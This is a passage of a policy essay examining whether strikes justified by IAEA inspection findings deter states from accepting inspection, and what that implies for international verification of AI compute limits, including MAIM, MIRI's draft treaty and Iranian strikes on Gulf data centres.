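| 2005 | 71 | 2013 | 122 | 2021 | 138 |
| 2006 | 78 | 2014 | 124 | 2022 | 140 |
| 2007 | 86 | 2015 | 127 | 2023 | 142 |
| 2008 | 88 | 2016 | 129 | 2024 | 143 |
| 2009 | 94 | 2017 | 132 | June 2025 | 144 |

The annual totals use the dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, except for Britain and 11 other European states. These states replaced earlier protocols with new ones, and the IAEA lists only the later dates, so the table counts them from their first protocol. The June 2025 figure comes from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which also records 47 states with safeguards agreements but no protocol in force.

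The number of protocols in force more than doubled in the two years after 2002, but much of the increase was not a response to the invasion. Of the 24 protocols that took effect in 2004, 15 belonged to European Union members that had signed together in September 1998, long before the invasion.

Signing dates are a better guide to what governments wanted at the time. Excluding states that later joined the EU's joint protocol, seven states signed in 2001, six in 2002, 12 in 2003, 11 in 2004 and 16 in 2005. All but one of the 2003 signings came after the invasion of Iraq began. Cuba signed that year despite four decades of American hostility.

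The number of signatures roughly doubled, whereas it should have fallen if the war had frightened governments in general away from inspection. The invasion did not necessarily cause the increase, since the IAEA had been urging states to sign since 2000, and more might have signed without the war.

The count is much less useful for detecting a small decline in willingness to accept inspections among the states that matter most, because it gives Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, whose protocol took effect in 2025, the same weight as a country with enrichment plants. It also misses governments that quietly drop plans to sign, or that keep a protocol but tell inspectors less. Some states had also stalled for reasons unrelated to Iran. Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia all signed in 2005 but still had no protocol in force at the end of 2024. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had not even asked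 the Board to approve one.

Any effect of the 2025 strikes will also be slow to appear in the figures. From 2016 to 2024, fewer than two protocols a year took effect on average, and the net increase in 2020 was zero. A year or two without new protocols would therefore be weak evidence that the strikes had deterred states from accepting them.

### What governments said after the strikes on Iran

In September 2025, three months after the strikes, Iran, China, Russia and several other states submitted a draft resolution to the IAEA's General Conference that would have prohibited attacks on nuclear facilities. The United States lobbied against it, and Iran withdrew it before a vote.

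A year later, after the second war, Iran asked the conference for a "zero-tolerance policy" on attacks against nuclear facilities and warned that such attacks could undermine safeguards, according to PressTV's *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026). PressTV's *15 nations reject attacks, threats against safeguarded nuclear facilities* (2026) reports that Iran, China, Russia and 12 other countries declared that nobody should ever attack or threaten peaceful nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards.

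The IAEA's 2026 General Conference agreed on none of its five usual resolutions, including the one on safeguards, Russia's mission said in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). These resolutions set priorities for the Agency's staff. The failure is a sign that governments were getting on badly, but the mission did not explain what had blocked agreement, and states that disagree over a text in Vienna can still admit inspectors at home.

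The members of the NPT also met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 for the treaty's review conference, held about every five years. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed earlier language condemning the attacks on its plants. The conference president said the sentence was "a very important reason" for the failure, though not the only one. The five recognised nuclear powers had also worked to remove specific disarmament commitments, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to their resistance as well as the war.

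The successive drafts are more informative about inspection than the failure itself is. Soldier of the Pen's *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a post on a blog about Iran and safeguards, compares them. In the first draft, the president called on states to use "maximum restraint" to avoid attacks like those on Iran. By the last draft, he had removed Iran's name from that passage but strengthened the demand, urging all states to refrain from attacking or threatening peaceful nuclear sites.

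The passage on Additional Protocols changed less. Every draft that the blog quotes encouraged states without a protocol to accept one and noted that the choice was theirs. The president dropped a sentence calling a safeguards agreement plus a protocol the "enhanced verification standard". The drafts do not show who objected to it or why. The strikes may have been the reason, but some governments had already insisted for many years that protocols were voluntary.

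The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises eight speeches from the closing meeting. None of the speakers threatened to restrict inspections. China's delegate came closest to arguing that attacks deter states from accepting inspectors, saying that arms control did not operate "in a vacuum" and that countries' security affected it. Brazil and Egypt, which have significant nuclear programmes and no Additional Protocol, joined four other countries in a statement of disappointment afterwards. In the part that Flatoff and Kimball quote, the six countries complained about the nuclear powers' inflexibility and did not mention the bombing of inspected plants.

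Most of these complaints were about the bombing of nuclear plants rather than the use of an inspection finding to justify it. The main exception came in September 2026, when the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Iran said this risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association. China, Russia and Niger voted against the resolution.

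The rest of the Board did not share their reluctance. The same 35 governments had voted on Iran in November 2025 and June 2026, and support rose from 19 votes to 21 and then 23. The resolutions differed, so the votes are not strictly comparable, but governments that saw Israel cite the Board's finding in June 2025 did not become less willing to vote against Iran.

### Who accepted wider inspection

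The first acceptances since the strikes came in 2026, from Guinea and Somalia, neither of which has a nuclear industry that could be attacked. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), delivered to the Board in June, congratulates both countries on bringing safeguards agreements and Additional Protocols into force that year. That would raise the number of states with protocols in force to 146 if nothing else has changed. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), delivered at the same meeting, mentions only the two countries' safeguards agreements, so the protocols are less certain.

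The number of states with both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind that covers all of a state's nuclear material, was the same six months after the strikes. The IAEA counted 138 in June 2025, and the two groups in the EU's figures for the end of the year, 75 and 63, also add up to 138.

Saudi Arabia is a more interesting case than Guinea or Somalia because it is Iran's regional rival and wants nuclear power. Until the end of 2024, it had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections in states with very little nuclear material. It then gave up the protocol and accepted ordinary inspections, but this was before the strikes, and it still had no Additional Protocol.

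If Saudi Arabia continues not to accept wider inspection, fear of attack may not be the reason. Dumbacher notes in *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* that the Trump administration was pursuing a nuclear cooperation agreement with the kingdom that lacked the non-proliferation standards earlier administrations had sought. A government has little reason to accept wider inspection if its main supplier will sell it reactors anyway.

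The United Arab Emirates has had an Additional Protocol in force since 2010. On 17 May 2026 a drone damaged electrical equipment at its Barakah nuclear plant. The Emirates did not shut the Agency out afterwards, and Grossi visited the plant two or three weeks later and met Emirati leaders, according to the IAEA (2026). But the attack had nothing to do with an inspection finding, so it is a weak test of whether attacks based on findings deter states from accepting inspectors.

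### The predicted chill

Just after the American strikes, Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicted that they would "likely have a chilling effect" worldwide. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Nonproliferation Chilling Effect U.S. Strikes on Iran Nuclear Sites Could Cause*, pointed out that Iran had declared material and admitted inspectors, who measured its uranium, and that Israel and the United States had then bombed the country. Dumbacher argued that any state planning to advance its nuclear programme, even for electricity, might now hesitate to be open about it.

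Her argument overlooks that Iran had also hidden sites and enriched uranium far beyond any ordinary civilian need. A government that had done neither could reasonably conclude that it was safe. In *Better-Than-Nothing Deals*, written in spring 2026, Dumbacher made a narrower and more cautious prediction. The war "could" discourage inspection among hedging states, meaning those that keep the material and skill to build a bomb without building one. This is more plausible because such states share the features that made Iran a target.

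Others worried about the treaty as a whole. On 23 June 2025 Grossi told the Board that the conflict "risks collapsing the global nuclear non-proliferation regime". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another American think tank, argued that the strikes could weaken the legal and diplomatic tools that stop other states from following Iran. CSIS's *Iran and the Changing Character of the Nonproliferation Regime* agrees that the treaty was weakening but points out that governments have other ways to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

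The strikes might also make some governments more willing to accept inspectors. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) sets out the argument that making a bomb programme more costly will deter states from starting one, and calls the net effect of force in Iran uncertain. A government that gives up its nuclear ambitions for this reason has less to hide from inspectors. But the same strikes could persuade one government to drop its plans and another to pursue its own where inspectors can't see.

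Most inspected states are unlikely to be deterred from accepting inspectors, because they face almost no threat of attack whatever the inspectors report. In June 2025, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had small quantities protocols, meaning they had almost no nuclear material. Many of the rest, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, are allies of the United States. A discrepancy in Japan's nuclear material accounts, for example, is unlikely to lead to an attack. If these governments refused inspection, they would lose trust and nuclear trade.

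That reply is convincing about the number of states affected, but less reassuring about the danger. Inspection matters most in countries that might want a bomb, which are also the ones their enemies might attack. If only three or four governments refused inspections, the number of protocols would hardly change, but inspectors could lose access to most of the places that worry them.

The evidence therefore supports a large deterrent effect only in countries that were themselves attacked, and even their governments had other reasons to refuse inspectors. Among states that hedge and have a powerful enemy, an effect is plausible but unproven. The best evidence for it is North Korea's statement, but North Korea made that statement after the inspectors had left. Among the great majority of states, any effect after 2003 has been too small to appear in the figures, and the few figures available since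 2025 show no sign of one.

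## Would states admit AI verifiers if a finding could bring an attack?

AI verifiers are the people, bodies or technical systems that would check whether a state or company is keeping agreed limits on AI. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this checking, but as of December 2026 no government has publicly agreed to admit foreign inspectors for it. Predictions about whether governments would agree are therefore based on analogy with nuclear inspection, the wording of the proposals, and a recent war in which data centres were attacked.

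### Proposals and talks

Most proposals would limit how much computing power developers can use to train a model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would eventually try out inspections of data centres. States without its certification could not import the most advanced chips.

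Researchers from Oxford, Stanford, Harvard and more than a dozen other organisations contributed to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. That November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which had American, Chinese and British authors, concluded that arrangements acceptable to both countries still needed research and testing.

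Governments have agreed to much less than admitting AI verifiers. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI with the United States, though Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that on 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Within a week they had agreed to set up an AI incident channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed to call AI "super intelligence" and to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

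*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but that neither side explained how this would work. These arrangements cover talks and warnings, and neither government has announced any inspections.

### What verifiers would see

The most useful guide to what inspectors would learn is a survey by Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. They assume that a cheating state would be rich and willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion.

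In the version that needs no new technology, a government would register every AI chip with its owner and location. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody moved them. They would compare each site's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw. They would also interview staff and use the operators' records to check what the chips were doing.

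Scher and Thiergart rated these measures for feasibility but did not rank them by value to an attacker, so the middle column below is an inference.

| What verifiers would learn | Value to an attacker | What satellites already show |
|---|---|---|
| Location of large data centres | High, but mostly available without inspectors | Construction, power equipment and heat, but not reliably whether the chips are for AI |
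| Location of small clusters of chips | High | Very little |
| Number and type of chips | Moderate: identifies the buildings that matter most | Almost nothing |
| Power use | Moderate: shows which sites are busy and what supplies them | Heat and large power equipment, but not the exact load |
| Training records | Low for bombing, high for theft and sabotage | Nothing |
| Names and work of staff | High for recruiting, threatening or killing them | Nothing |

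The difference between large and small sites matters because a state could cheat by using many small ones. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A site with 5,000 draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and the world already has some 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could soon train one large model across 20 such sites, at an extra cost it could easily afford. Inspectors would then have to know about the small sites too. That makes the transparency-security trade-off especially awkward, because inspectors would most need the locations that an attacker could not find from space.

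Training records would not help anyone plan a bombing, but governments may guard them more closely than anything else. To prove that it had described a training run truthfully, an operator would keep the data, the settings and saved copies of the unfinished model, so that verifiers could repeat parts of the run and compare results. Anyone who stole these records could copy the model. Scher and Thiergart write that in some possible futures this material would be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons. They describe ways to check the records without revealing them, but most of these need years of development.

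AI staff may be easier to harm than the buildings. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people can contribute to leading AI models or to the chips behind them, and suggest tracking and interviewing these people. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. There is no evidence that inspectors supplied their names, but a government that had to present its AI researchers for interviews would have reason to worry that they could be targeted too.

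A patient observer could also learn a lot by combining harmless-looking data. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, argues that a monitor could discover how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even regular certificates marked only "compliant" might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected state must also consider what better AI systems might extract from the same data years later.

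### Deterrence by sabotage

Some proposals link detection directly to force. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could then dominate all others. A threatened state would covertly sabotage the rival's training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or, if that failed, bomb them. If every power expects this, none will risk an open bid for dominance. The authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

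MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states will probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn these threats into stable deterrence. The measures in the original proposal include telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see inside the data centres.

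That last measure is close to inspection, and it could help or harm the state that accepts it. A visit may prevent a mistaken attack if it finds an ordinary commercial service, but it may provoke an attack if it finds an unusually large training run. MAIM has no equivalent of the IAEA's Board to vote on what the evidence means. Each government would decide for itself, as the United States claimed the right to do over Iraq in 2003.

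AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals cannot reliably observe each other's progress, and that this is a bigger problem for MAIM than its proponents acknowledge. Scher and Thiergart's work supports the criticism. Besides the small sites, they cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year as methods improve. A rival who watched only the largest data centres could miss a dangerous project or mistake a safe project for a dangerous one.

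Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also rejects the scheme. The nuclear comparison is weak at a critical point, because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate for an attack that nobody could overlook, while under MAIM a government must recognise from partial evidence that a project is about to become dangerous, and act first. Hendrycks and Khoja still think deterrence is the best option available. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the forecast into separate claims about what China and other powers will expect and do, which remain predictions. No government has said that it attacked a rival's AI project for this reason.

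If the forecast is right, though, refusing inspectors would also be dangerous, because a nervous rival would have to guess what was inside. In the worked example about Iraq, a high enough risk of attack after a refusal made admitting inspectors safer, whatever they might report. MAIM could have the same effect on a government that believed the threat.

### A treaty that permits strikes

In November 2025 MIRI published the full text of a possible treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. Runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in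 a monitored facility.

Under Article XII, "Protective Actions", a member state may sabotage AI hardware by cyberattack, seize chips or launch military strikes on AI hardware if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the limits, or is about to. Strikes are a last resort. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

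The provisions differ sharply from the IAEA's.

| Question | IAEA | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges compliance? | A Board of 35 governments, by majority vote | A council of the United States and China at first, by consensus |
| Who receives the inspection data? | The Secretariat, which may give the Board specific information it needs | The United States and China receive everything, unfiltered |
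| What does a violation imply about intent? | Nothing about a weapons programme | Unauthorised work above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence |
| Who may use force? | Nobody, on the IAEA's authority | Any member with credible evidence, as a last resort |

The draft's assumption about intent would have changed the argument over Iran. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement, but Israel had to rely on its own intelligence to claim that Iran was working on a bomb. Under the draft, an attacker that could prove an unauthorised training run above the limit would not need to prove the run's purpose. The assumption is there for a practical reason: a developer's intentions are hard to establish, and its drafters believe that waiting could end in human extinction. But it also removes the distinction between breaking the rules and building what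 they are meant to prevent, which inspectors in the nuclear cases were careful to preserve.

An attacker also would not need to wait for a formal finding. The council can recommend Protective Actions, but Article XII lets a single state act on evidence it finds credible, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus and the text does not bar a government from judging its own case, the United States and China could each block a ruling against themselves. Each could also block a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) on its own territory. Other members would have no such veto and would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours.

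The draft bases all this on Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Most lawyers who assessed the June 2025 strikes rejected a similar argument. Members arguably accepted the risk by signing, but Article XII also applies to states that never joined.

Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for Protective Actions. In both cases states did use force over weapons programmes, but Iraq afterwards kept inspectors out for almost four years, and Iran never reopened the bombed plants to them. Scher and colleagues do not discuss these consequences when they present the precedents, although their treaty depends on continuous inspection.

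They put the threat in writing because they consider it essential to making their treaty work, and they think that stating it allows limits on its misuse. Other agreements leave it unspoken. This is a serious argument, because governments have attacked without any such text, and a published list would give others conditions to hold them to. But the attackers of 1998, 2003 and 2025 also published reasons, and selective quotation was one of the main problems with those reasons.

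### Data centres under fire in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that one in Bahrain was damaged when a drone landed nearby (Fortune 2026). Kahn (2026) counts all three as struck. Banking and payment services failed. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

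RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* judged it "highly likely" that Iran meant to hit the sites in the Emirates, given how accurate its other strikes had been. An Iranian news agency then published the Revolutionary Guards' list of "legitimate targets", which included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Millennium Post's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centres?* says the first hit in Bahrain may have been unintended, and cites a *Financial Times* report of another drone strike on an Amazon site there on 1 April.

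On 2 April the Guards said they had struck Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data centre in Dubai. They called the strikes a response to the killing of Iranians, "directed at disabling the terror machine", as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). American or Israeli forces had reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran in March, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

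Iran justified the strikes by treating American technology companies as part of its enemy's war effort, and did not cite inspections or limits on AI. The strikes are evidence that a state will attack data centres and can find large commercial ones without an inspector's help, but not that a verification finding would lead to an attack. They also give governments more reason to worry about a register that lists sites their enemies have not yet found.

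### Why weaker states might hesitate, or agree anyway

A state that cannot retaliate has the most to fear from a system like MIRI's. Such a state would have to tell the two strongest military powers where its chips are, and would have no vote on how to interpret the data. The best evidence that it might refuse is Iran's silence since 2025 about where its enriched uranium is. Like that uranium, chips can be moved, and their owner may prefer to keep their location secret.

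But the analogy applies to few countries. Most have no prospect of training a leading model, just as most NPT members have almost no nuclear material, and inspection would be a small burden for them. Those that do want advanced AI need chips from a handful of foreign companies. If Belfield's scheme worked, a country that refused inspectors could not buy those chips. Nuclear suppliers never had as much leverage over their customers, yet Libya and Iran both accepted wider inspection in 2003 when it came with the prospect of a deal.

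China is building its own chip industry and could weaken that hold by selling to states that refuse inspection. MIRI's draft treaty deals with this by making China one of the two governments in charge. Staying out of the treaty would not keep a state safe either, because members could attack a non-member on the same evidence. A weak state might therefore join out of fear and then hide its most valuable chips, much as Iraq accepted inspection in 1991 but concealed its weapons programmes.

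### Why the United States and China may fear spies more than bombs

Unlike Iraq, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so an open strike by either on the other's data centres could start a catastrophic war. Cold War arms control is a closer precedent for them. The Americans and Soviets were also vulnerable to each other, but under their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles they let each other's inspectors monitor former missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors weighed and sometimes X-rayed vehicles as they left.

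It did not lead them to grant much access, either. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered, Daley writes, because scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake by instruments alone, and every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. The later missile monitors could examine what left a factory but could not go inside. AI verifiers would probably need to be inside the data centre or have equipment there.

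The country leading in AI also has a reason to refuse inspectors that has little to do with being attacked. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a technical lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress speeds up. Inspectors who saw training methods could shorten that lead. Daley thinks the two countries might accept limited monitoring to avoid surprises, but only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leader thinks it can win outright, it will not want to warn its rival.

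China would have its own reason for caution. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and an honest count could reveal which ones had reached China despite the restrictions, and perhaps how. Washington could then close the route. Bessent kept export controls out of his September proposal, Stanciuc reports, but it would be hard to set up a chip register without addressing them. Disclosure would bring economic punishment rather than a military attack, but the assurance dilemma would still apply, because China would have little reason to be open unless it believed that it would not lose more chips as a result.

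Nuclear weapons may also be a poor defence against sabotage. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges with Stuxnet, a computer weapon discovered in 2010. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attack is weak evidence of what either superpower would risk against the other. But a sabotaged training run can look like an accident, and a government that cannot prove who caused it will find it hard to retaliate. Records of when a run would take place, and on which machines, would help a saboteur. So although these two countries can deter a bombing, espionage against them could still lead to an attack.

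### Measured uranium and ambiguous AI

Before the first war, governments disagreed about what Iran meant to do with its enriched uranium, but the IAEA's figure for the stock was hard to distort, and experts could calculate how many bombs it might yield. A verifier might likewise report how many operations a training run had used, but that number has no fixed relation to danger.

At the rate of improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years:

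10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

That is below the level at which MIRI's draft requires any report. To prevent this, the draft would ban research into better methods, and it would let officials lower the limits if it happened anyway. But a state could obey the letter of the agreement while its rivals sincerely believed it had become dangerous, or it could break the limit with a model of no military interest.

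Verifiers might also be unsure what the chips were doing. Training a new model and running an existing one for customers use the same hardware, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheater might disguise training as ordinary use by slowing it by about 20 percent. Verifiers who relied on power readings might only be able to say that they could not rule out forbidden training. That finding could be easy to misrepresent, as the IAEA's phrase "not able to verify" was when it concerned uranium.

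Some AI findings would be much clearer. Thousands of undeclared chips in a military bunker would be hard to explain away, and cameras might record a violation in progress. States' first declarations of their chips are more likely to cause trouble. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, the world already had millions of AI chips and, as far as they knew, no central record of where they were. An honest government could lose track of several thousand that companies had resold or scrapped. It would then be in a position like Iraq's in 2003, when two governments treated gaps in the accounts of old weapons as grounds for war.

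An attacker would also have less time to resolve such doubts. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning". Bombing the data centre would then achieve little, because the copies could be anywhere. A strike would make most military sense early in a training run, when evidence of what the model could do would be weakest.

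## Ways to keep inspection findings from serving an attack

A government would have less reason to fear inspectors if nobody could use their work against it. Diplomats and researchers have suggested legal bans on attacking inspected sites, stricter rules for reports and votes, and technical methods that let inspectors check compliance while learning little else. An attacker can use inspections to justify an attack, time it or choose its targets, and each proposal helps with only some of these.

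| Remedy | Effect on justification | Effect on occasion | Effect on targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or pledge against attacks | Makes an attack harder to defend in law | None | None, unless the attacker obeys it |
| Separating reports from votes | Slight | Some, if governments cannot choose the report's date | None |
| Stating what a report does not show | Makes misquotation easier to expose | None | None |
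| Fixed period for correction | Weakens a claim of last resort | Rules out one date but may create another | None |
| Limits on sharing data | None | None | Strong, if the inspectors keep their secrets |
| Hiding data from the inspectors | None | None | Conceals what a site does, but not where it is |

### Bans on attacking inspected sites

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, an inspected site, in 1981. Twelve days later, the UN Security Council passed *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which noted that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA had vouched that they were working. The resolution called the raid "a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards regime", told Israel not to do it again, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. But it set no penalty, amount of redress or deadline. Israel did lose aid under an IAEA technical assistance programme, according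 to Israel National News. Israel later bombed nuclear sites in Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025.

IAEA members have condemned attacks on nuclear facilities for four decades without producing a binding ban. The General Conference's 1985 resolution, *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks*, declared that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities, or threat of one, violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the Agency's Statute. It also urged governments to adopt "binding international rules" soon, which suggests that members thought the existing law was not enough. A 1990 draft resolution for the UN General Assembly went further, stating that an attack on a safeguarded facility would oblige the Security Council to act immediately. Even that wording would not have removed the veto, so the United States could still have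 blocked any action over its own strikes in 2025.

The IAEA's *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009) shows that by 2009 the General Conference was only noting its earlier resolutions and recording that members had held "a thorough discussion". The draft ban that Iran withdrew in September 2025 would have revived the subject. It stated that safeguarded facilities "shall not be subject to any kind of attack or threat of attack", but it also condemned the June strikes as unlawful, so members would also have been voting on the war. AFP's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities* (2025) reports that Iran's ambassador blamed the withdrawal on American "pressure and intimidation". Manila Bulletin's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure* (2025) quotes the American envoy, Howard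 Solomon, as saying the draft "painted a deeply inaccurate picture of recent events".

Darya Dolzikova, writing for RUSI, suggests giving safeguarded facilities special protection in international law, so that governments under suspicion have more to gain from staying in good standing with inspectors. The main objection, she notes, is that a ban on attacking these facilities would limit the use of force against an imminent threat of proliferation. A state could build most of what it needs for a bomb in declared plants and rely on the law to protect them.

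Any such treaty would therefore have to say when a site loses its protection, and the obvious answers are all unsatisfactory. If a non-compliance finding were enough, the Board's vote of 12 June 2025 would have ended the protection of Iran's plants hours before Israel bombed them. The finding would then have helped Israel justify the attack far more than it did in the foreign minister's letter, which gave it a single sentence. If protection outlasted the finding, Iran could have gone on enriching uranium to 60 percent while its plants remained legally protected. The treaty could leave the decision to the Security Council, but this would add little to the Charter, under which the Council can already authorise force.

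A ban might still be useful as a clearer rule. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, points out that the existing law of war protects only nuclear power reactors with little or no military value. It does not cover enrichment plants, which attackers have most reason to bomb. The protocol Iran demanded in 2026 would not fill this gap, because it concerns how inspectors should visit a site after an attack.

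### The pledge between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have kept a promise not to attack each other's nuclear sites since the 1990s. The raid on Osirak was part of the reason. In the years after the raid, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might bomb its enrichment plants, perhaps with Israeli help. Mehmood recounts that at an IAEA meeting in Vienna in 1983, the head of Pakistan's nuclear programme warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer such an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to attack, and they signed an agreement three years later.

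India and Pakistan's agreement, reprinted as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), has only three articles. Each country must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" any nuclear installation in the other. Every 1 January, each tells the other the latitude and longitude of its installations. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that they did so for the 35th consecutive year in 2026. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* reports that the pledge also held during the fighting of 7–10 May 2025. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls it the only instrument between the two countries that they have always carried out.

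The two governments found ways to make the lists of targets they exchange nearly useless for bombing. In the 1999 lists, the only ones available to the public, both countries gave coordinates in degrees and minutes but left out the seconds. They also blurred the locations further, and for some sensitive sites gave the coordinates of a nearby town. Mehmood estimates that a listed site could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 3 to 6 kilometres, which at the upper end covers about 113 square kilometres.

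Mehmood also argues that each side may leave out sites it wants to keep secret. This reading is generous, because the agreement requires each party to give the location of "its nuclear installations and facilities" and makes no exceptions. But neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking this rule, and both seem content with the vagueness.

It is hard to know how much the pledge itself has achieved. Critics such as Toby Dalton think that fear of nuclear retaliation, not the pledge, protects the sites. Mehmood replies that the pledge forces commanders to seek political permission before striking a nuclear site, and has let both countries spend less on air defence. Ten years after signing, however, Pakistan evidently did not think it could rely on the agreement alone. In May 1998, on the eve of its nuclear tests, it warned India not to attack Pakistani nuclear sites because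 it had reports of a joint Indian and Israeli raid. India answered that it would honour the agreement.

The pledge also protects weapons work, as opponents of a general ban fear such a ban would. It covers enrichment plants whatever their purpose, and both countries tested nuclear weapons while it was in force. It does not make inspection easier to accept either. During the negotiations, Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts. India feared that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce mutual inspections, and Pakistan dropped it. The pledge is therefore a good precedent for two armed rivals not attacking each other's sites, but not for protecting a weak state that admits inspectors and cannot retaliate.

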